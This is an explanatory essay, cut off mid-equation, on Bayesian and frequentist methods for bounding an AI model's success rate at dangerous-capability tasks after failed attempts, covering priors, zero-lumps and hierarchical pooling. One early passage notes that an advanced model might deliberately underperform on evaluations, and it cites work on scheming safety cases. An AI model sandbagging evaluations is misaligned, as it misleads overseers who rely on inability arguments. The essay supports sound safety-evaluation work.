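# Pooling Evidence with Bayesian Models to Bound What an AI Model Can Do

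## What failed attempts can bound, and for which quantity

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. Often a model fails every attempt at a test task. It might still succeed at some rate over many more attempts, so anyone arguing that the model is safe needs an upper limit on that rate. Bayesian methods can lower the limit by pooling results from the task with results from other tasks, earlier versions of the model and related models. How much weight these other results should get depends partly on data and partly on assumptions.

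*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as a check on whether a model is approaching, or has passed, a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. Evaluators use proxy tasks because they cannot let an amateur build a bioweapon to test whether a chatbot helps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. Evaluators might test whether terrorists could get a weapon recipe from a chatbot by checking whether it correctly answers more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development. They might test whether a model could support itself on the internet by asking it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

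A safety case is a structured argument that deploying a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest kind that Clymer and colleagues discuss is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing, even with every restriction removed. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, observed that developers had relied mainly on inability arguments until then. They divide the testing behind such arguments into four steps. Evaluators map the capabilities that a harmful plan requires, write tasks that measure them, run the tasks to estimate how likely the model is to solve each one, and combine those estimates into a single probability that the model has the capability. They note that evaluators usually don't write down explicit probabilities, which leaves the last step,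 where pooling applies, to judgment.

A model that has completed a task can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated capability a lower bound. Arguing that a model cannot do a task requires an upper bound, and failures are weak evidence for one, for two separate reasons. First, the evaluators may not have elicited the model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues point out that careful prompting can raise performance a great deal and that an advanced model might underperform on purpose, so they want developers to train the model further on demonstrations of the task before drawing any conclusion. Second, the model may have been unlucky, and the statistics of failed attempts address only this second problem.

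An attempt is one run of a model at one task, scored as success or failure. The success rate is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds under a stated setup, which includes the model version, prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rule. Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a change in the prompting or scoring changes the measured rate without changing the model. Every bound on a success rate therefore holds only for the setup that the evaluators tested.

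In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over one network in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete the other, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from the failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and its results on the simulated networks were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later, a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in its training) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A bound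 computed from the earlier failures could have been correct for the earlier checkpoint but useless for the newer one.

### A bound from failures alone

If the true success rate at a task is p and the attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 5%, twenty attempts all fail 36% of the time, so twenty failures in a row do not show that the rate is zero.

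The standard frequentist bound comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean run of failures becomes implausible, with 5% as the conventional mark for implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.9%, because at any higher rate, twenty straight failures would have less than a 5% chance. For n straight failures, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), noting that even at n = 20 it gives 15% against an exact 14%. They applied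 it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% depending on the series, higher than most readers would infer from "no major complications".

The 95% attached to this bound means that an evaluator who always computes the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rates are. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 13.9%.

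The formula can also be solved for the number of failures needed to exclude a given success rate. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, a figure Kaur also gives, and excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000. That many attempts is feasible for short questions with quick answers but may not be for long tasks. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts at one task would use up to about 30 billion tokens.

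*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator names the success rate at which a capability starts to matter for policy, then tests whether the number of successes in n attempts rules out a rate that high. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few attempts for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail all of twenty attempts 82% of the time, so twenty failures cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

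Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential procedure, in which evaluators check as they go whether they have seen enough to stop. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average, so a test that would have needed 3,000 attempts still needs at least 1,800 on average.

They also derive two corrections for judging several capabilities at once. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 13.9% on each of ten tasks and makes twenty attempts at each. There is a 40% chance that it fails all twenty attempts on at least one task, so an evaluator who reports inability whenever every attempt fails will often be wrong about at least one task. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tasks, which raises the upper bound on each task's success rate from 13.9% to 23.3%.

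More attempts would not answer every complaint about published results, because a bound on a success rate helps only if someone has said which rate would be too high. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, objects that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

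### Bayes' rule and the three degrees of pooling

The frequentist bound for a task uses only the attempts at that task, while a Bayesian analysis can also use other knowledge. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the success rate p that expresses what the evaluator believes before the test. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after the test, in which the weight of each possible rate is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability of the observed results at that rate. The probability of n failures is (1 − p)^n, so failures shift weight from high rates to rates near zero.

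A uniform prior gives every rate between 0 and 100% the same weight. After twenty failures, 95% of the posterior lies below 13.3%. This is the Bayesian upper bound, and it supports the statement people want to make, that the rate lies below 13.3% with 95% probability. That probability depends on the prior, and the bound is close to the frequentist 13.9% because the prior happens to be uniform. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that other priors commonly called uninformative give much lower bounds.

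Bayes' rule also shows how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the data's probability under one rate to its probability under the other. Kaur works through a case with 520 prompts and no harmful response, comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The same result would be strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would be expected to give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts.

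In a hypothetical test, a model makes twenty attempts at each of ten tasks of one kind, such as ten different network intrusions, and fails all 200. What the evaluator can conclude about any one task depends on how that task is related to the other nine.

With no pooling, the evaluator treats the tasks as unrelated. Each task has its own twenty failures, and the frequentist bound for each is 13.9%. With complete pooling, the evaluator treats the tasks as identical, so 200 failures spread over ten tasks count the same as 200 failures at one, and the bound drops to 1.5%. This ninefold improvement comes from the 180 attempts at other tasks and the assumption that they are just as informative about this one. With partial pooling, the evaluator treats the tasks as related but different, and uses the data to estimate how different they are.

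A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, illustrates no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling with 18 baseball players, each of whom had batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits. His estimated chance of a hit is 40% with no pooling and 27% with complete pooling, which gives every player the same estimate. Over the rest of the season he made 127 hits in 367 at-bats, or 35%. Max Alvis had 7 early hits, for an unpooled estimate of 17%, and later made 14 in 70, or 20%. Both men's later results fell between their own early record and the group's average, and partial pooling is meant to produce estimates in that range. It can do so here because the players' records differ visibly, so the model can estimate the spread between players. Ten tasks with no successes on any of them would show no such differences from which to estimate the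 spread.

### Four quantities that a bound may concern

"The model's success rate at network intrusion" could mean at least four things, and the same 200 failures constrain them very differently, so it matters which one the 1.5% bounds.

The 1.5% bound can be read as a limit on the average success rate over the ten tested tasks. Under this reading it holds even if the tasks are nothing like each other. For any given average, failing every attempt is most probable when all ten rates are equal, so a calculation that assumes equal rates can err only by setting the bound too high, which is the cautious direction. Of the four quantities, this average is the easiest to bound and probably the least useful for a safety argument.

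Another quantity is the success rate on one particular tested task. The attempts on that task alone bound it at 13.9%, and any lower figure relies on data from the other tasks. Adding up all the attempts gives a bound of 1.5% on the average rate across tasks. Treating that figure as a limit on each task assumes complete pooling, often without anyone noticing. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which the average is not close to the rate on either task. An agent succeeds 20% of the time at one task and 80% of the time at another, and the first comes up three times as often, so its average is 35%.

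Evaluators often care about the rate on a new task of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, formalizes this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. Estimates of the two can be similar while their uncertainty differs, because the uncertainty about generalized accuracy also includes the effect of which questions happened to be in the benchmark. The report covers 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy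 but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. It separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, mentions two sets of reasoning problems that look equivalent if only the averages are reported, because a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the set about reading simple tables, the models were more consistent on any single question but varied more from one question to the next. The reverse was true on the set about logical fallacies.

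An inability argument usually depends on generalized accuracy, or on a quantity even further removed from the test results. The worry is about intrusions into networks that no evaluator has replicated, rather than the ten in the test suite, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* remarks that real-world tasks do not come from a standardized test set. In the example, complete pooling gives an eleventh intrusion the same 1.5% upper bound as the other ten. With no pooling, failure on those ten tasks is no evidence about the eleventh, so under a uniform prior its upper bound stays at 95%. More attempts at the same ten tasks would not show which bound is closer to the truth because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, they do not reduce the uncertainty about unobserved tasks.

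Another quantity is the chance that the model can do at least one of the tasks. Safety decisions often depend on this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as focused on whether a model has any of the capabilities specified in advance. An attacker will likewise use whatever works, regardless of the model's average across tasks.

A low bound on the average success rate is very weak evidence about how success rates vary between tasks. Consider two patterns that both average 1%, which is under the 1.5% bound. In the even pattern, the model succeeds at every task 1% of the time. In the lopsided pattern, it succeeds at one task 10% of the time and never succeeds at the other nine. The probability of 200 failures in 200 attempts, with 20 attempts at each task, is 13.4% under the even pattern and 12.2% under the lopsided one. By Bayes' rule, the test shifts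 the odds towards the even pattern by a factor of only 1.1, so someone who suspected the lopsided pattern beforehand should suspect it almost as much afterwards.

The two patterns give an attacker who can retry very different chances of success. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In twenty attempts at the model's best task, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in the even pattern and an 88% chance in the lopsided one. The best task's success rate could also be above 10%. If it were 13.9% and the other nine tasks were impossible, all 200 attempts would still fail one time in twenty. The frequentist calculation therefore gives the same upper bound for the highest of the ten rates after 200 failures as for a single task's rate after twenty.

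To estimate the probability that the model can do at least one of the ten tasks, the evaluator has to define "can do", for example as a success rate above 10%. With no pooling and a uniform prior on each task's success rate, it was practically certain before the test that the model could do at least one, because ten independent rates spread evenly over the whole range will almost never all fall below 10%. After 200 failures, the probability is still 69%. With complete pooling and a uniform prior on the one shared rate, the probability after the same failures is less than one in a billion. Real tasks lie somewhere between unrelated and identical, and the evaluator can learn very little about where from a test with no successes.

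## Choosing a prior when one task has no successes

If a model has failed all twenty attempts at one task and the evaluator has no other results to pool, the choice of prior alone can move the 95% upper bound on its success rate from 13.3% to almost zero. Most commonly used priors are beta distributions, which keep the arithmetic simple and make it easy to see which part of the answer comes from the prior.

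### Updating a beta prior

A beta distribution is a curve over the success rate p with two positive parameters, a and b. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and its average is a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). To apply Bayes' rule after n failures, the evaluator multiplies the curve by (1 − p)^n, the probability of those failures. The result is another beta curve with b + n in place of b, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. A success would add one to a in the same way. Statisticians call this combination of a beta prior and a count of successes the beta-binomial model.

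Because each result adds one to a parameter, the parameters work like counts. Winkler and colleagues interpret a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials. In a capability test, a is the number of imagined earlier successes and b is the number of imagined earlier failures. Neither has to be a whole number.

When a = 1, the upper bound has a simple formula. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(b + n), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

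upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)).

This is the frequentist formula with b extra failures. The uniform prior has b = 1, so 20 failures count as 21 and the bound is 13.3% instead of 13.9%.

An evaluator can also choose the bound first and solve the formula for b. To report a bound of 5% after twenty real failures, b has to be about 38. To report 1%, it has to be about 278, or fourteen imagined failures for every real one. A reader can then ask whether the evaluator's background knowledge is as informative as 278 failed attempts. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) similarly reduces the choice of prior to asking an expert whether certain borderline priors are plausible.

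### Priors meant to add no information

Many analysts want a prior that has little influence on the result, and statisticians have proposed several. The uniform prior goes back to Bayes and Laplace. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a rule that Harold Jeffreys devised so that the answer would not depend on the scale used to express the rate. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is named after J. B. S. Haldane, although Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that Jeffreys had published it eight months earlier.

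All of these priors have the form Beta(a, a). When a is below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with peaks at 0% and 100%. Failures remove the peak at 100% and leave the one at 0%.

| Prior | Average rate after 20 failures | 95% upper bound after 20 failures | 95% upper bound after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.4% | 9.0% | 0.95% |
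| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.05% | 0.017% | 0.0017% |

As a approaches zero, so does the bound. At a = 0, the Haldane prior has infinite total weight. Observing only failures leaves that weight infinite, so the prior gives no usable posterior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that these priors are not really uninformative when the event has never happened. They also object that every symmetric prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a rare side effect of a drug. This objection applies to some capability tests but not all, since a new model may well succeed more than half the time at a task its predecessor always failed.

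Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among the supposedly uninformative ones. They found that only the uniform prior and one proposed by the statistician Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. That is a reason to choose the uniform prior if the aim is to match the frequentist bound, but an evaluator with only that aim could report the frequentist bound itself.

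### Why imagined successes matter more than imagined failures

Twenty failures are strong evidence against high success rates but do almost nothing to distinguish between low ones. The probability of failing all twenty attempts is 12% if the true success rate is 10%, 82% if it is 1%, 98% if it is 0.1% and 99.8% if it is 0.01%. So below about 1%, the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior. That shape depends on a, and a small value of a puts most of the weight on extremely low rates.

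More failures do not fix this, because they push the whole curve towards zero without changing a. In the table, going from 20 to 200 failures divides every bound by roughly ten, but the uniform prior's bound stays about one and a half times the Jeffreys prior's. The influence of b does fade as failures accumulate. Adding ten imagined failures to the uniform prior lowers its bound by almost a third after 20 real failures, but by only 5% after 200.

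Bayesian Spectacles' *Another Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* covers the opposite case, in which every trial is a success. Three friends predict whether each of a cook's pancakes will be vegan, and all of them are. Two of the friends start out nearly certain that the pancakes will be vegan, with priors of Beta(300, 3) and Beta(100, 3), while the third has a vague Beta(3, 2) prior. The confident friends predict better at first, but after enough pancakes the third overtakes them. Each success raises the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged, so in the long run the friend with the smallest second parameter predicts best.

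A single success would settle much of the disagreement between priors. After one success in twenty attempts, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 20.7% and the Haldane prior gives 14.6%. With no successes, the uniform prior gives 13.3% and the Haldane prior gives no usable bound. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) give a similar example with 75 trials in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. If 40 trials succeed, almost any prior will do, but if all 75 succeed, the analyst has to be very careful. They argue that a prior that works well for one result may work badly for another, though they do not want analysts to pick the prior after seeing the data.

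D'Agostini's *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* suggests calculating the 50% bound as well as the 95% bound, as a simple check on the prior. After 50 failures, the uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 5.7%, which sounds reasonable. It also gives even odds that the rate is above 1.3%, which a physicist looking for a very rare process would be embarrassed to claim. Both statements follow from the same posterior, so anyone who rejects one should not report the other. After 20 failures at a hacking task, the uniform prior gives even odds that the model's success rate is above 3.2%, and evaluators would disagree about whether to accept that.

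D'Agostini offers a prior for rare events that treats several orders of magnitude as equally likely, so a rate between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. Such a prior needs a lowest possible rate. Twenty failures can't help anyone choose among the lowest rates below, but the upper bound depends on that choice. If the rates run up to 100%, the upper bound after twenty failures is 4.1% with a lowest rate of one in ten thousand, 2.6% with one in a million, and 1.6% with one in a billion.

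### An informative prior for a rare side effect

If no prior is neutral, an evaluator might as well use one that reflects real knowledge. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with contrast agents, which radiologists inject to make organs visible on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the standard agent.

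They chose a prior for the new agent's risk with an average of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%, five times that average. The beta distribution that fits is Beta(0.042, 27.96), equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients, it becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96), with an average of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%. They also tried priors with the same average but equivalent to anywhere from 1 to 5,000 patients, and the bound changed a lot but never rose above 0.4%.

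Before any patient received the new agent, their prior already had an upper bound of 0.75%, less than half the bound that 167 clean cases can establish on their own. Adding those cases lowered the bound to 0.11%, and that drop depends heavily on the parameter a being as small as 0.042.

D'Agostini's check shows that a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior gives even odds that the risk is below two in a billion. Nobody could know that about a new drug, and Winkler and colleagues did not set out to claim it. They chose the average and the 95% point, and the beta formula determined the rest of the curve. A Beta(1, 665.7) prior has the same average and looks stricter before the data, with an upper bound of 0.45%. After the 167 patients, its bound is 0.36%, more than three times the bound from their prior. An evaluator who builds a prior this way should check the whole curve, especially the part below the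 rates that the test can detect.

### A cautious input with an incautious answer

Winkler and colleagues became interested in these problems because of a real case, which *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes more fully. In an experimental screening programme, Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The programme had screened 13,000 babies before her without a positive result, and her parents wanted to know how likely she was to have the disorder.

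The answer depends on the false-positive rate, which is how often the test wrongly flags a healthy baby. Nobody had yet seen a false positive. If the rate is zero, Casey certainly has the disorder. If it is 3 in 13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, the probability that she has it is only 1.7%. Assuming a high false-positive rate could lead a doctor to do too little here, because it makes a serious illness look unlikely, even though it sounds like the cautious assumption.

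After talking to the test's developers, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has an average of one false positive per 1,000 healthy babies. The 13,000 negative results lowered the average to 1 in 14,000, which gave a 5.3% probability that Casey was ill. Other reasonable priors gave different answers. A prior concentrated more tightly around 1 in 1,000 gave about 0.9%, and a looser prior with an average of 1 in 4,000 gave about 11%. Follow-up tests found that Casey did not have the disorder, so her result was the test's first false positive.

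In the same way, a cautious bound on an older AI model's success rate can hide a newer model's progress. Suppose an evaluator takes the bound of 13.3% as the older model's success rate and then tests a newer checkpoint, which succeeds once in twenty attempts. A model with a 13.3% success rate would succeed at least once in twenty attempts 94% of the time, so the new success would not suggest any improvement. But if the older model's true rate was 0.1%, it had only a 2% chance of at least one success, and the new checkpoint is probably a large advance.

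Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior that reflects everything known, rather than a conservative one, and report the full posterior instead of one pessimistic number. Decision-makers can then take what they need from it. For Casey that was the average false-positive rate, but a hospital planning to screen thousands of babies would need the whole distribution to predict the number of false alarms.

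### The objection, the reply and safety claims

The journal that published the 2002 paper later printed two responses. Browne and Eddings, in *Letters to the Editor*, wanted methods that need no prior. Browne proposed a more accurate shortcut, 3/(n + 1.7), for people who prefer the frequentist bound. Winkler replied that prior knowledge matters most when samples are small, and he objected to the "mindless, uncritical use of simple formulas". He also pointed out an error in Browne's version of the exact formula, which Browne had said few people know.

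Eddings's objection was more serious. He doubted that any probability distribution can represent ignorance, so he proposed a method that doesn't require people to agree on a prior. It reports every success rate that makes the data at least 1/k as likely as the best-fitting rate does. After n failures, this range runs from zero to 1 − k^(−1/n). For twenty failures, the two usual choices of k, 8 and 32, give upper limits of 9.9% and 15.9%, and k = 20 gives 13.9%, the same as the frequentist limit.

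Winkler agreed that researchers should report how well each rate explains the data, but he also wanted them to commit to a prior, report the posterior, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. He argued that someone usually has to make a decision, which requires a posterior probability, and that many readers can't easily produce a prior or do the calculation themselves. Eddings had already accepted that decisions call for realistic priors, so they disagreed less than the exchange suggests.

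This compromise is harder to defend for safety claims. In the medical examples, the people choosing the prior had no stake in a low estimate, but an AI developer that wants to release a model has one. If the developer chooses too small a value for *a*, the failed attempts can't correct it. The old contrast agent was also a sensible guide to the new one, but a new AI model is usually built to outperform its predecessor. The predecessor's success rate is therefore a poor centre for the prior unless the evaluator allows for improvement between models.

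A cautious system can still use realistic estimates, as US nuclear regulation does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) set US policy on calculated accident risks. According to *Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making*, the Commission wants these calculations to be "as realistic as practicable" and to help remove unnecessary conservatism. It also keeps its traditional defence in depth, which relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. Those layers provide the margin for error, so it doesn't have to be built into the risk estimate.

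Winkler's approach seems right for estimating the success rate in an AI safety claim, provided the evaluator also publishes the bound that needs no prior. A report might give a bound of 13.9% from the failures alone and 3% with an informative prior, then explain what justifies the difference. If the model is safe to release at 3% but not at 13.9%, the case for releasing it depends on the prior. Evaluators can also search for the least favourable prior consistent with what they know, although this gives up some of the benefit of having a prior.

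### A lump of probability at zero

Every beta prior with *a* > 0 assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero. An evaluator who starts with one of these priors would still assign zero probability to the model being unable to succeed, even after a million failures.

The philosopher C. D. Broad found a version of this problem in 1918, as Etz and Wagenmakers recount. If someone examines m of the n things in a population and finds that all m have some property, a uniform prior gives a probability of only (m + 1)/(n + 1) that all n have it. Jeffreys later complained that, by this reasoning, we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees always bear apples. For a model that has failed twenty times and will make a million attempts in total, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.002%, so the uniform prior makes at least one success almost certain even if the task is impossible.

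Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys solved the problem by giving a general law some probability of its own from the start. In a paper that he presented in 1931, Haldane turned this into a usable prior. He put a lump of probability k on a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over the other rates. If the rest is uniform, the probability after n failures that the rate is zero is

(n + 1)k / (nk + 1).

With k = 0.5 and n = 20, 95.5% of the posterior is at zero, so the 95% upper bound is zero.

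| Prior probability that the rate is zero | Probability after 20 failures | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 70.0% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 0% | 7.0% |

The model may still be able to do the task even when the bound is zero. The 99% bound from the same posterior is 7.0%, and the model has a 2.2% chance of succeeding at least once in its next twenty attempts. An evaluator who uses a lump should report the probability that the success rate is zero separately from the range of the nonzero rates, because a single bound doesn't show how the two combine.

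The 95.5% also depends on what the evaluator believes about a model that can do the task. Under the uniform part of the prior, such a model would succeed about half the time on average, so twenty failures are strong evidence of inability. Suppose instead that a capable model would succeed at most 5% of the time, with every rate up to 5% equally likely. Starting from the same 50% lump at zero, twenty failures raise the probability of a zero rate to only 61% and lower the upper bound only from 4.5% to 4.0%. A uniform prior is fairly cautious on its own, but combined with a lump at zero it makes inability look much better supported.

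Gelman and colleagues object to treating uniform priors as a safe default, and their objection applies here. A uniform prior can amount to a strong claim that large effects are likely. Their example is a published finding that attractive parents have more daughters, based on a survey of about 3,000 people. With a uniform prior on the difference, the data give a 99.2% chance that it is real. But the share of girls among newborns hardly varies between groups, and a prior that reflects this reduces the estimated difference from 8 percentage points to almost nothing.

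### When a lump is justified

Statisticians still discuss how to build the lump. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) traces the potential need for one to Jeffreys and proposes a slightly different way to include it. For a capability test, whether the evaluator has any reason to think the rate is exactly zero matters more than how the lump is built.

Etz and Wagenmakers describe an example in which genetics gave Haldane a good reason for both the position and the size of his lump. He wanted to know how often two genes of a primrose get separated during inheritance. If they lie on different chromosomes, the rate is exactly 50%. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different ones with probability 11/12. Haldane therefore put a lump of 11/12 on the 50% rate. The data could still overturn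 it. When 160 of 400 seedlings showed a separation, the probability of the 50% rate fell from 92% to 2.8%.

He had less information when he argued for a lump at zero. One of his examples was the belief that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He wrote that there were good but inconclusive reasons for it, and that very large samples had contained no such atom. At about the time he presented the paper, Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of 2.01. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so the rate that Haldane thought might be zero was very low but not zero.

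Similar mistakes are easy to make with language models. A model picks each token partly at random, so it usually has some chance, however small, of producing a correct answer. Putting a lump of prior probability at exactly zero makes sense if something in the setup blocks success, for example if the task requires sending data to an outside server and the model has no network connection. That lump applies only to that setup and no longer makes sense once someone connects the model to the internet. If the evaluator merely thinks the model isn't capable enough, a prior with a lot of weight on low success rates and no lump at zero represents that belief better.

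The evaluator can't distinguish these cases using the failed attempts. If the evaluator moves the 50% lump from a success rate of zero to 0.1%, it still holds 95.4% of the posterior after twenty failures, almost the same as before. But over a thousand attempts, a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with no chance at a rate of zero.

### What the failures contribute on their own

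A likelihood ratio separates the evidence in the failures from any prior. This is the factor by which a clean result shifts the odds between two candidate success rates. Kaur writes the higher, worrying rate as p_u and the lower, acceptable rate as p_s. After n failures the ratio is

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

After twenty failures, the likelihood ratio for a success rate of 10% against one of 1% is 0.15. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the 10% rate a probability of 13%. For 1% against 0.1%, the ratio is 0.83, and the same person should still give the higher rate a probability of 45%. For 0.1% against 0.01%, it is 0.98, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which is right. D'Agostini recommends plotting (1 − p)^n for every rate p, which compares each rate with zero. The curve is near 0 at high rates, which the test has practically excluded,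 and near 1 at low rates, which the test can barely distinguish from zero. He uses the term "sensitivity bound" for a limit drawn between these two regions, and he stresses that no such limit can carry a probability like 95%, because that would require a prior.

The ratio also shows how many attempts a given prior replaces. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. When the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, this takes 915 attempts without a success. A regulator who starts from odds of 1 to 10 needs a factor of only 10, or 458 attempts. The more favourable prior therefore replaces 457 attempts without a success, and anyone who disputes that prior can ask for the extra attempts to be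 run.

Better tests can provide more evidence than more attempts. The two rates in the general form of Kaur's formula are the chances that a test elicits harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. With a fixed set of prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns shift the odds by less than a factor of 8.

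Each campaign counts as a single attempt, however many prompts it involves, because the experts adapt each prompt to the model's previous answers. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators must run it on a model they know has the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

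## Pooling across tasks with a hierarchical model

Results on similar tasks can replace some of the guesswork in choosing a prior. If an AI model has failed at nine network intrusions, an evaluator has some reason to expect a low success rate at a tenth. A hierarchical model quantifies that expectation by treating the tasks' success rates as draws from a common population and estimating the population from all the results at once.

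### The equations

The beta-binomial version has three lines. For task i, with n_i attempts, s_i successes and a success rate of p_i,

s_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

p_i ~ Beta(a, b)

(a, b) ~ hyperprior

The symbol ~ means "comes from this distribution". In the first line, the number of successes at a task depends only on that task's rate. In the second, the rates of all the tasks come from one beta distribution with parameters a and b. An evaluator with a single task has to choose a and b, but here they are unknown, so the third line gives them a prior, called the hyperprior.

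The second line is the same for every task, which assumes that the tasks are exchangeable. This means that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to think success is more likely on one task than on another. An evaluator who knows that three of the ten networks are much easier to break into should not use this model unchanged, but could split the tasks into groups or add difficulty as a predictor.

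It often helps to describe the population by its average, m = a/(a + b), and by r = a + b, which measures how alike the tasks are. The larger r is, the closer the rates lie to m.

The logit-normal version replaces the beta distribution with a bell curve on the scale of log-odds:

s_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

logit(p_i) = μ + σ z_i

z_i ~ Normal(0, 1)

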